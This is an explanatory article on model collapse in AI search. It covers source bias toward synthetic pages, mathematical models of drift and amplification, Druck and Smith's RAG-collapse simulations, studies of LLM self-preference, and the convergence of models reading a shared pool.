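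The synthetic pages had other advantages. An article that combines several pages may cover a query more fully than any one of them. The added keywords directly raise a page's BM25 score. This may be why BM25 favoured synthetic pages here but mostly favoured human text in Dai and colleagues' tests, where Llama 2 had only rewritten each passage. The language-model ranker was also scoring its own writing, which it may rank higher than other text.

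Machine-written pages did not always rank well. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with synthetic pages that contained deliberate factual errors. When these pages made up two thirds of the pool, they filled 19% of BM25's top ten results and less than 0.1% of the language model's.

In the main experiment, answer accuracy stayed between about 68% and 71% while the sources behind the answers changed almost completely. A company that tracked only accuracy would see nothing wrong. But by the end, about eight of the top ten pages came from a single model that had reworked the same ten originals, so any agreement among them would not be independent confirmation. Yu and colleagues call this a collapse in source diversity, though they infer it from the shares of synthetic pages and didn't measure how varied the pages or the answers were. The scoring also assumes that each question has a reference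 answer, so we can learn little from the experiment about questions like the basketball one.

Accuracy may not always hold up this well. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the synthetic pages were more often correct than the pages they replaced, which would help keep accuracy up. Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!* that machine-written text in the pool makes retrieved results less reliable and RAG systems perform worse.

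The 0% starting point is also uncertain, because Google's results probably already included some machine-written pages, which Yu and colleagues would have counted as originals.

GPT-5-nano wrote all 20 articles from the original pages alone, so the article added in round 20 was no further removed from its sources than the one from round 1. The experiment therefore measures a single pass of the loop. On the real web, a chatbot asked for an article midway through this process would base it on whatever pages then ranked highest. If half the pool were machine-written, about seven of its ten source pages would be too.

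## Why would variety shrink as text is read and rewritten?

Variety can shrink through drift, when rare answers disappear by chance because language models work from small samples. It can also shrink through amplification, when language models repeat a common answer more often than their sources do. The simple models below illustrate both processes and show which conditions matter, but they leave out too much to forecast what will happen on the web.

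### Drift

Suppose someone rolls the die from Druck and Smith's example ten times, reweights it to match those rolls, and then does the same with the reweighted die. We can measure variety as the chance that two rolls show different numbers, which is 5/6, or about 0.83, for a fair die.

Rolling the reweighted die is the same as picking one of the ten recorded rolls at random. One time in ten, two picks land on the same record, so they must match. Otherwise they land on two separate rolls of the old die, which differ as often as before. With N rolls per generation, the expected variety after t generations is therefore

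H_t = H_0 × (1 − 1/N)^t.

With ten rolls, variety falls by a tenth each generation, from 0.83 to 0.75, then to 0.675, and to about 0.29 after ten generations. Eventually the die shows only one number. Larger samples slow the loss. Variety halves in about seven generations with ten rolls, but in about 700 with 1,000 rolls. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, points out that population geneticists use the same formula for the random loss of gene variants.

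Drift doesn't favour any particular answer. Riis shows that a word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, while the random swings around it add up. If many people repeated the die experiment, about a sixth would end up with a die that shows only 2s.

Rare answers usually disappear first, because a sample is more likely to miss them. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for how soon this happens in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*. If each generation copies N texts, an answer with a small starting share p has vanished by generation t with probability of about e^(−2Np/t). For example, if one text in 10,000 gives an answer and each generation copies 100,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that the answer is gone after 20 generations. To test the formula, they repeatedly retrained a small neural network on its own predictions of sequences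 made from 30 symbols. Over 100 runs, the network lost its first symbol after an average of 311 rounds, and the spread of times closely matched the formula.

Even a little fresh human text limits drift. Gilestro calculates that if each generation adds m fresh samples to a much larger number of copied ones, variety settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the human source. One fresh sample per generation keeps 67% of the variety and ten keep 95%, however many copies there are. These figures are for overall variety, and keeping a rare answer takes far more fresh text. If one human text in 10,000 gives an answer, 10,000 fresh texts have only a 63% chance of including it.

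### A pool that keeps its old pages

Old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear, so a mathematical model in which each generation of text replaces the last exaggerates drift. Suppose instead that a pool starts with ten articles, six for Michael Jordan and four for LeBron James. A language model repeatedly picks an article at random, writes another for the same player and adds it to the pool. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

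Early picks matter because an extra Jordan article makes Jordan more likely to come up next time. But each new article is a smaller part of the pool than the one before. The article that brings the pool to k articles lowers the expected variety by a fraction 1/k², which is 1/121 for the eleventh article and 1/10,000 for the hundredth. If the pool starts with n articles and grows forever, the expected variety falls only to n/(n + 1) of its original level.

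The chance that two random articles disagree falls from 0.48 to about 0.44 when the pool starts with ten articles, while a pool that starts with 1,000 loses only 0.1% of its variety. Jordan's final share still depends partly on luck. In the ten-article pool, it ends between about 45% and 75% in roughly two-thirds of runs, but neither player ever disappears.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a model retrained on a growing dataset of its own output. If the model copies the data faithfully, its answers drift only a limited distance, and they drift less when the original dataset is larger.

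A chatbot, however, reads only the pages that rank near the top of the search results. If new pages push old ones out of those results, as they largely did in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot no longer reads the old ones, just as if they had been deleted. Drift could then be fast even on a growing web.

### Amplification

So far, models have copied answers in proportion to what they read. To see what happens when they don't, let p be Jordan's share of the text that models read, h his share of fresh human text, and s the generated share of new text. If models that read a Jordan share of p write about him with a share of g(p), and new text replaces the old each round, the next share is

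p′ = (1 − s)h + s × g(p).

This formula tracks averages, so it leaves out drift.

With faithful copying, g(p) = p, and the gap between p and h is multiplied by s each round. Suppose 60% of human text favours Jordan, 90% of new text is generated, and Jordan's share has reached 90%. It then falls to 87%, 84.3% and eventually 60%. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves the same for language models that developers retrain on a mix of human and generated text. If the generated share is fixed below 100%, the model eventually returns to the human mix.

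Hardt also shows that keeping old text slows this recovery. When new text, 90% of it generated, replaces the old each round, the gap halves about every seven rounds. In a pool that keeps everything, the total number of rounds has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. So a growing pool preserves both its original variety and any distortion already in it.

Now suppose that models amplify the common answer:

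g(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This rule squares the odds. If Jordan leads James by 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and squaring them gives 2.25 to 1, or 69%. It is also what Marchi and colleagues' formula gives for a model sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If half of new text is generated, the first round gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 69.2%, or 64.6%. Later rounds push the share further:

| Generated share of new text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Settles at |
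|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 68% | 80% | 91% | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The 75% can be checked by converting it to odds of 3 to 1. Squaring those odds gives 9 to 1, or 90%, and the average of 60% and 90% is 75%.

James never disappears completely, because 40% of human text still favours him. But if about 4% of all pages favour him, about two-thirds of random ten-page samples would include none of those pages, and a chatbot that read only such a sample would encounter no disagreement.

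When 90% of new text is generated, the result also depends on the starting point. If Jordan's share of the text starts below about 49%, perhaps because a few early articles happened to go against him, it falls to about 6% under the same formula, even though 60% of human text favours him. When half of new text is generated, his share reaches 75% from any starting point.

Amplification also changes how much fresh human text is needed. Ten human texts per generation are enough to limit drift, however many copies there are. But in the amplification formula only the share of human text matters, so ten human texts among thousands of generated ones would hardly help.

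Marchi and colleagues prove that even in a growing pool, slight amplification eventually lets one answer dominate unless enough outside data comes in. But this can take a long time. If 60% of the articles in a pool of 1,000 are for Jordan, adding 100 articles under the squaring rule raises his share only to 60.8%.

Models can become alike just by reading the same pool of text, but losing the minority answer takes drift or amplification. Suppose one model names Jordan 90% of the time and another 30%. If both read a pool in which 60% of the answers name Jordan, and both reproduce that mix exactly, each will name him 60% of the time. The models have converged (Wang and colleagues analyse this kind of convergence mathematically), but each one's answers have become more varied. The chance that two answers from the same model differ has risen from 18% for the first model and 42% for the second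 to 48% for both.

### Evidence from preference tuning

Whether real models amplify what is already common has to be tested, and some learning systems do the opposite. Gilestro found that two small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of variety. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty types of image to one within fifteen generations.

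Preference tuning is a likely source of amplification in chatbots. Developers usually first fine-tune a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference tuning, they then collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that annotators systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that they do so even when two answers are equally correct, and that collecting more judgments doesn't remove the effect.

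This taste could produce the squaring rule. Suppose ratings include a bonus for familiarity, equal to α times the logarithm of an answer's probability under the untuned model. Preference tuning commonly maximises the rating minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the untuned model. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the best tuned model raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. If α equals β, the power is 2.

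Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, followed two open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, through training on 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a digit. Before fine-tuning, different wordings of the same request produced very different mixes of answers. After supervised fine-tuning, all wordings produced almost the same mix, which closely matched the untuned model's answers to one particular wording. Preference tuning and later reinforcement learning then concentrated the answers on the most common options in that mix. By the end, the share of answers going to those options was about 43% higher than in the untuned OLMo 2 and 28% higher than in the untuned Tulu 3. The concentration didn't appear when the task was to pick a number from 1 to 500.

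In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 on more ordinary tasks. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. Averaged over 15 tasks, the chat version kept 34% of the untuned model's variety. Supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the original variety, preference tuning 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. A version that reasons before answering kept 38%, and it lost nearly all the rest during supervised fine-tuning, on examples from just two other models. Versions tuned only with reinforcement learning kept 93%.

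Preference tuning is only part of the cause, because the examples used in fine-tuning matter too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data.

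Some of the drop in variety does not harm users. On one programming benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues attribute about 62% of the drop to the model giving fewer wrong answers. In story writing, a model used as a judge picked the tuned versions' stories more than 97% of the time, even though those stories were more alike.

Tuning may not be the only source of amplification. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic and no outside text. The models kept using new words, but the conversations stayed close in meaning to where they began, while Reddit discussions on matching topics ranged more widely. Models with weaker safety tuning did not range more widely, and a single model reading its own output showed a similar pattern. Kong and colleagues suspect that models reinforce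 whatever already dominates the text they read. But the range of meanings within each stretch of conversation shrank only slightly over time, by 0.02 on a scale up to 1, so the experiment is better evidence that models fail to explore new ideas than that they lose variety they once had.

### Summaries and rankings

Summarising can also amplify the majority view. Suppose a model reads three random pages and reports only the answer that most of them give. If 60% of pages favour Jordan, the model will name him 64.8% of the time, or about 75% of the time if it reads eleven pages. Reading more pages strengthens the effect because the majority in a larger sample is more likely to match the overall majority. A summary that reports the split between Jordan and James would avoid this.

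The evidence on real summaries is indirect. In Karouzos and colleagues' chat version, preference tuning reduced variety especially sharply on summarisation tasks. But they measured how much repeated summaries of the same document differ, and a model could write nearly identical summaries that all mention the minority view. A more direct test of amplification is to compare a model's output with its sources. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites a 2025 finding, called "generative monoculture", that models' output is already less diverse than their training data. For retrieval, the equivalent test is to compare the model's answers with those in the retrieved pages.

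Ranking could amplify a common answer if pages that give it tend to rank higher. Source bias, a preference for machine-written pages, raises the generated share of what models read but doesn't by itself favour Jordan over James. If models read 70% generated text instead of 50%, roughly the shift in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and follow the squaring rule, Jordan's share of their reading settles at about 86% instead of 75%.

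## What happens when a model retrieves articles made from its own answers?

In simulations, the model usually ends up giving the same answer every time, an outcome that Druck and Smith call RAG collapse. In August 2026 they reported 1,528 simulations covering 1,019 different questions, and 1,216 of them (79.6%) ended in collapse. (According to Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, the company's own version of the paper, Smith is its chief executive and Druck its chief AI officer.)

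### One round of the simulation

Each simulation starts with one question and at least five web pages that a commercial AI system cited when answering it in January 2026. Simulations of OpenAI models used pages cited by ChatGPT, while those of Gemini and Claude used pages cited by Google's AI Overviews. Druck and Smith removed the web addresses, numbered the pages and shuffled them every round. They instructed the model to answer the question thoroughly and cite every page that informed its answer.

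The model answers the question ten times. Druck and Smith then strip the citations from one or more of the answers and have the model expand each into an online article. These articles join or replace the original pages, and the model answers the question ten more times. The model's weights never change, so any change in the answers comes from the pages it reads and from sampling.

The simulation has three versions:

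- **Replace All** swaps every page for an article based on one of the previous round's answers. From the second round on, the model reads only its own articles. It runs for ten rounds.
- **Replace One** swaps one original page per round for a new article, so the originals run out after about ten rounds. It runs for 20.
- **Search** keeps the original pages in a pool and adds one article per round. An embedding-based search then picks the ten chunks of text that best match the question. It runs for up to 30 rounds.

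Search is the most realistic of the three versions because the articles have to compete with the original pages for a place in the model's input. The other two versions assume that the model retrieves the articles.

Druck and Smith define collapse differently for two kinds of question. Entity questions, which compare named things, count as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same things. For editorial questions, which ask for more general advice, GPT-5.2 checks ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the question counts as collapsed if it judges the answers in every checked pair to be paraphrases of each other.

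Neither definition is perfect. A restaurant that appears in 95% of a model's answers has only a 60% chance of appearing in all ten, so a question can be very close to collapse without being counted as collapsed. Ten matching answers also don't rule out a rare alternative that would appear in the next fifty. And if one editorial answer differed from the other nine, the ten sampled pairs would all exclude it about 8% of the time.

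### How often the answers collapsed

The table gives the share of questions that met the definition in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles, and in the last round.

| Version | Model | Entity questions, first → last round | Editorial questions, first → last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
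| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

Across all the simulations, about 8% of questions had already collapsed in the first round. As a control, Druck and Smith ran simulations without adding any self-authored references. In these, the answers varied only as much as expected from sampling and did not collapse.

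More than half of the simulations behind the headline figure of 79.6% (844 of 1,528) used GPT-5.2 in the Search version, and 75% of those collapsed. Gemini and Claude were used in only 105 simulations each, all in the Replace One version. On the questions shared by all three model families, Gemini's answers collapsed less often than the others', but most of the confidence intervals overlap. The families also started from different pages, so the comparison is rough.

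Collapse often came quickly. In the Replace One version with GPT-5.2 Chat, 22.8% of entity questions had collapsed by the second round, after an article had replaced one of the five to ten original pages. When articles replaced all the pages at once, the figure was slightly higher, at 28.7%. For editorial questions, the two figures were 50.9% and 64.9%, but many of those questions had collapsed before the model read any of its own text.

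Drift alone would reduce variety much more slowly. Suppose that in the Replace All version each name appeared in the answers as often as it did in the ten articles, apart from chance. By the formula from the die example, about 39% of the original variety would remain on average after nine replacements. In the experiment, the answers to 88% of entity questions no longer varied in which names they included. The model must therefore be doing more than repeating names in proportion to how often they appear in its sources.

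### Which names survive

One of the entity questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Twitch is a site where people broadcast themselves live, mostly playing video games. With the original pages, all ten of GPT-5.2's answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc, two named Squeezie, and Ninja appeared often. After five rounds of the Replace One version, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all ten and Ninja was in none.

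Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, and different streamers remained in the answers each time. So the loop reliably removes variety, but chance affects which answer is left. Because the web is shared, everyone who used the same chatbot would get the list from the one loop that actually happened, even though the lists from nine separate loops might together be quite varied.

Names that appeared in few of the first answers usually dropped out. Names that appeared in all of them rarely did, though about 7% to 10% had disappeared by the end. For example, when GPT-5.2 Chat answered a question about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers. By the fifth round of the Replace All version, every game was in all the answers or none, but the list kept changing, and by the tenth round *Half-Life* was gone. Answers can therefore agree completely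 with one another and still move further from the original sources.

Names near the top of an answer also survived more often. They tend to be the same names that appear in most answers, so it is hard to tell how much position matters by itself.

Part of the mechanism is that answers generally mention a name more often than the pages do. Druck and Smith found this by counting, for questions with ten original pages, how many pages and how many of the ten answers mentioned each name. The number of answers levelled off once about five pages mentioned the name. This is a form of amplification, but a careful person who read ten lists of streamers and wrote one thorough list would probably also include anyone who was on half of them.

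In a loop, however, the extra mentions build up. If the answer that becomes an article includes xQc, one more page may name him next time, and he becomes more likely to appear again. If it leaves out Ninja, the new article may replace a page that named him. Names therefore get pushed towards all of the answers or none. (In the earlier basketball model, each answer picked one player, so Jordan could gain only at James's expense. A list can gain several names at once.)

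Answers were less likely to collapse when the first answers to a question were longer and named more different things. The correlation between the number of things named and collapse was −0.34, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation. Some of that may come from the definition of collapse, since a longer list has more names on which ten answers could disagree. The number of things named can't fully explain the differences between models, because Claude and Gemini both named more than GPT-5.2 Chat did, yet Claude's answers collapsed at least as often as GPT-5.2 Chat's.

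### Why one article has so much influence

To find out why a single article could change so many answers, Druck and Smith looked at which pages GPT-5.2 Chat cited in the second round of the Replace One version, when one self-authored reference competed with the remaining originals. Self-authored references had a citation rate of 38.9%. The rate was 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% for those it classed as human-written. (The 38.9% has nothing to do with the identical figure for the AI-written share of ChatGPT's citations in January.)

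AI-written pages weren't enough on their own to cause collapse. About 40% of the original pages in this experiment were AI-written, but only 3% of the entity questions had collapsed at the start.

Another possibility is that the articles were better sources. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored references scored higher on most of them, especially on answering the question directly, where they led by 1.23 points. They also led by 0.78 on relevance and 0.74 on thoroughness. They tied with the originals on accuracy and scored slightly lower on specificity.

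Druck and Smith then compared only pages with perfect scores for directness, organisation and relevance. The 75 self-authored references in this group had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the 118 originals. In a regression that held all eight quality scores constant, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while AI authorship of an original page added nothing measurable. The raw gap between self-authored and human-written pages was 31.5 points, so the quality scores account for only about five of those points.

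The 26 points still don't show that the model favours pages *because* it wrote them. Unlike the originals, a self-authored reference contains the answer the model gave after reading nearly the same pages, and the scores don't measure this difference. Suppose the model reads ten pages about streamers and is likely to name Kai Cenat, xQc and three others. One original page might support two of those names. An article made from the model's last answer probably supports most of them, so it is the natural page to cite. An article that a person copied out of ChatGPT by hand would have the same advantage.

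Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a complete, direct answer from a preference for the model's own style. Some of their early trials suggest that a complete, direct answer matters. Collapse was slower when the search returned smaller chunks of text, which break a full answer into pieces. It was faster when they gave the model its raw answers without first turning them into articles.

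### Do models prefer their own writing?

Druck and Smith suspect self-preference, models' tendency to rate their own text above other text of the same quality. The best-known evidence comes from a different task. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, without labels showing who wrote which.

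The three models favoured their own summaries. Without human ratings, one model's preference could just mean that its summaries were better. But for every pair of models in the experiment, the chances that the two gave their own summaries of being better added up to more than 100%. If both had judged the summaries the same way, the total would have been exactly 100%. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than Llama 2's, Llama 2 would have given its own 30%.

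Panickssery and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well the models recognised their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. The researchers treat this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition contributes to self-preference.

Newer tests disagree about how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than a panel of other models did. Models favoured answers from their own family about as much. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that self-preference persists even when the judge has to follow a detailed scoring guide, and is stronger for text the judge recognises as its own.

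Other studies cast doubt on self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the problem is hard and it can't tell which answer is right. A fair test is whether the judge picks its own wrong answers more often than equally bad ones from a similar model, and only about half of the previously reported cases passed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared from blind judging after the researchers controlled for the quality of the text and the severity of each judge. Labelling a text as the judge's own did shift the scores, but labels can't explain Druck and Smith's result, since their pages carried only numbers.

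Models might instead share a general preference for machine-written text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time. But after accounting for each description's appeal across all the models and each model's preference for machine text, the models picked their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6 points). Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should keep this in mind.

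A shared preference among models for machine-written prose doesn't fit Druck and Smith's data well either, since AI-written originals gained almost nothing in citations. If neither a model's own style nor machine style in general explains the 26 points, the article's content is the most likely explanation. This inference is tentative because the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Tests with retrieved passages

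Experiments on retrieval give similar results. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 two passages containing the same correct answer. The models answered a question and reported which passage they had used. When the machine-written passages were paraphrases of human ones, neither model showed a clear overall preference for its own. The researchers then had the models write passages directly from a question and its answer, which is closer to what Druck and Smith did. GPT-3.5 chose these passages 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on the other. Llama 2 chose them only 38% and 57% of the time, so the effect of writing passages directly seems to vary by model.

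Rewriting a page without changing its content also has little effect on how well models use it. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave four models five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 factual questions, either in their original form or rewritten by Llama or Gemma. A small Llama model answered 80.0% of the questions correctly from the originals, and 79.8% from either model's paraphrases. Across most of the tests, accuracy depended mainly on whether the rewritten pages still contained the right answer. The experiment measured accuracy, though, and a model could cite its own family's text more often without becoming less accurate.

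When passages contradict each other, it is especially hard to tell whether a model favours one for its authorship or its content. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found that when a model-written passage conflicts with one retrieved by a search, models tend to follow the model-written one, even when it is wrong. Żatuchin reanalysed those results too and found that models favoured their own passages by about 15 percentage points. But passages from the same model family had nearly the same advantage. A passage that a model writes from memory also contains the answer it would give without retrieval, so it may favour the passage just because the claim matches that answer.

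Whether a model over-cites its own articles for their style or their content affects how much models influence each other. If ChatGPT over-cites only its own prose, Claude's articles should influence it much less than its own do. If it over-cites any page that neatly states the answer it was about to give, an article by Claude could have the same effect as one of its own whenever the two models would answer alike, and so could a person's article that gives the same answer.

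### How far the result carries over to the web

No new human text enters any of the simulations. In the Search version, a question that starts with ten original pages has up to 29 self-authored articles in its pool by the last round, or about 74% of the total. On the real web, sportswriters and game reviewers keep publishing. Druck and Smith left out new human text because they would have had to guess how much arrives and what it would contain. But the earlier amplification model suggests that such text could determine whether a minority answer survives, so their collapse rates are not forecasts for the real web.

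Each article also summarizes a single answer to the same question that the model will get again. A real blogger might add opinions or combine several sources, and the next user will probably phrase the question differently. In the Search version, articles compete for a place in the results with only a handful of pages on the same question, whereas a real article competes with everything else in a search engine's index. Druck and Smith found that their search returned self-authored text more often than expected by chance, perhaps because the text closely matched the question, but a commercial search engine may rank it quite differently.

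The design could make the effect look too small. The original pages may already have included articles made from the same model's answers, which would reduce the contrast between the first round and the later ones. Druck and Smith also added only self-authored pages, so repeatedly adding other kinds of AI-written pages might still cause collapse.

Commercial chatbots may already have some protection, such as filters for near-duplicate pages. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company is "constantly refining" its search index, its ranking and its models' behaviour. It isn't clear from that statement whether OpenAI does anything about models retrieving articles made from their own answers.

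The largest gap is that no model read another model's articles, so the results don't show that one model's text can collapse another's answers. A direct test would keep the Replace One design but vary the new page, using the model's own digest, a different model's digest, or a human-written article with the same list of names. If all three had the same effect, the cause would be the content, but if only the model's own digest had an effect, the cause would be self-preference. Druck and Smith say some of their follow-up work is already under way, but no such test appears to have been published by early December 2026.

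## Do different models that read one shared pool converge?

*LLM Web Dynamics*, by Wang and colleagues, reports the closest published test, in which three different models converged while reading from and posting to the same pool. After 60 rounds, their average answers were about a quarter as far apart as at the start. Druck and Smith cite this as evidence that different models move towards each other. But the experiment is small, and it lacks the comparisons needed to tell how much of the change came from the models reading each other.

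### Three models and 20 posts

The pool began with 20 human-written posts about cryptocurrency. The models were versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models behind commercial chatbots. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and answered the same question about Bitcoin 40 times. The 40 answers showed what the model typically wrote, but each model added only one answer per round to the pool.

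Old posts stayed in the pool and no new human posts arrived, so the human share fell quickly:

| After round | Posts in the pool | Written by models | Half of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 25 |
| 20 | 80 | 75% | 40 |
| 60 | 200 | 90% | 100 |

The models' weights never changed, so one model could influence another only through retrieved posts.

### Measuring the distance

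As explained earlier, Wang and colleagues measure how far apart two models are by the distance between their average embeddings. Call this distance D₁₂ for models 1 and 2, and so on. With three models, these distances form a table of three rows and three columns, called a distance matrix. The diagonal is zero, because each model is at no distance from itself, and every other distance appears twice. To follow the whole table with one number, they take its norm, which means squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root:

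‖D‖ = √(2 × (D₁₂² + D₁₃² + D₂₃²)).

The norm fell from about 20 to about 5. If the three distances were equal, each would be the norm divided by √6 and would have fallen from about 8.2 to about 2.0. Embedding distances have no natural unit, so the fourfold fall matters more than the absolute values.

A norm of 5 could also mean that two models had become identical while the third was still 2.5 away from both. Even identical models would show a small measured distance, because each model's average is estimated from 40 random answers. If a model's answers typically lie a distance s from their average, the two models would appear about 0.22 × s apart.

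The models' answers to the Bitcoin question became more like each other's, and each model's own 40 answers also became less varied. The norm doesn't measure the second change directly because it uses only the averages. But less varied answers make those averages more precise, which by itself slightly lowers the measured distance.

Faithful copying should remove little variety from this pool. By the earlier urn calculation, a pool that starts with 20 posts and keeps them all would retain about 95% of its variety. The models may have amplified common views, or their answers may have become steadier because they were reading more posts at once. Their first answers may also have been more varied than the human posts.

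### Why a shared pool should bring models together

Wang and colleagues support the experiment with a simpler system that they can analyse mathematically, in which each language model is replaced by a Gaussian mixture model. A Gaussian is a bell curve. A mixture model has several of them, called components, and produces a value by picking one at random and drawing from it. In this case, we can think of each component as a type of answer, such as "Bitcoin will rise" or "Bitcoin will crash". All the models share the same fixed components and differ only in their mixture weights, the probabilities of picking each component. (These are separate from the weights inside a language model.)

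Suppose one model picks "rise" 90% of the time and another 30%. Each reads k posts from the pool, and each post moves the model's probability by 1/k of the remaining distance towards that post's answer. If w is the probability of "rise", and z is 1 for a "rise" post and 0 for any other, then

new w = (1 − 1/k) × w + (1/k) × z.

After k posts, the model's old probability has a weight of (1 − 1/k)^k in its new one. This weight is 0.349 for ten posts and 0.366 for 100, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.368, as k grows. The rest of the new probability comes from the pool. Because both models draw on the same pool, this part is the same for both on average and cancels when we subtract one model's probability from the other's. The expected gap therefore shrinks to about 1/e of its size each round, from 60 percentage points to 22, then 8, then 3.

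The argument makes three simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the components are well separated, so that a model can always tell which component a post came from. Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models*, a companion paper by some of the same researchers, give a formula that shows what happens otherwise. Let "rise" be a bell curve of width σ centred at −1 and "crash" one centred at 1. A model that reads a post at position x counts it as "rise" to the degree

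w / (w + (1 − w) × e^(2x/σ²)).

For a clear "rise" post at −1 and a width of 0.5, this is over 99.9% even for the model that starts at 30%. But for a post exactly halfway between the two, it equals w, so the first model counts the post as 90% "rise" and the second as 30%. Each model's reading of the ambiguous post matches the opinion it already held, so the gap between them doesn't close at all. This assumption matters because real posts about Bitcoin are often hedged.

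The proof also starts from an empty pool, while the experiment started with 20 human posts. Those posts don't affect the gap, since all the models read from the same pool, but they do affect where the models end up. Suppose all three models start at 90% "rise" and half of the 20 human posts are "rise" posts. Under the rule above, the expected share of "rise" settles at about 53%. The models move most of the way to the human mix in the first few rounds, before they have added many posts of their own. By round 60, models would have written 90% of the pool, but its split of opinion would still be close to the original.

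The last simplification omits renormalisation, which rescales the mixture weights to add up to 1. This is harmless if every weight moves according to the rule above, because the weights then add up to 1 anyway. If a post moved only its own component's weight, rescaling would change the others too, and the gap might close at a different speed.

### From the average gap to real agreement

The proof sketch shows that the average gap shrinks to zero, but this doesn't imply its conclusion that the average *absolute* gap, which ignores the sign, does too. If the first model is 30 points above the second in half of all runs and 30 points below it in the other half, the average gap is zero, but the models are always 30 points apart. The variance of the gap, which measures how much it differs between runs, also has to shrink to zero.

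The variance comes from the models reading different random posts. If "rise" posts make up a share q of the pool and each model makes k independent random draws per round, the variance of the gap settles at

2 × q × (1 − q) / (2k − 1).

When 60% of the posts are "rise" posts, the typical gap is about 16 percentage points for models that read ten posts a round, 5 points for 100 posts and 1.5 points for 1,000. Reading half the pool without repeats makes these figures somewhat smaller. Averaging over many draws therefore supplies the missing step, as long as the number of draws keeps growing. It keeps growing in the mixture model because the models read more posts as the pool grows. The conclusion is right, but the sketch needs this extra step.

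But full agreement comes much more slowly than the 1/e rate suggests, because that rate applies only to the gap the models start with. Chance also creates a gap, and the models have to read about four times as many posts to halve it.

A commercial chatbot reads a limited number of pages however large the web gets. Under this rule, two chatbots that each read their own random ten pages would never converge exactly. But if they used the same search engine and got the same ten pages, most of the chance differences would cancel out. Ranked search could therefore make models converge faster than the random reading in the experiment.

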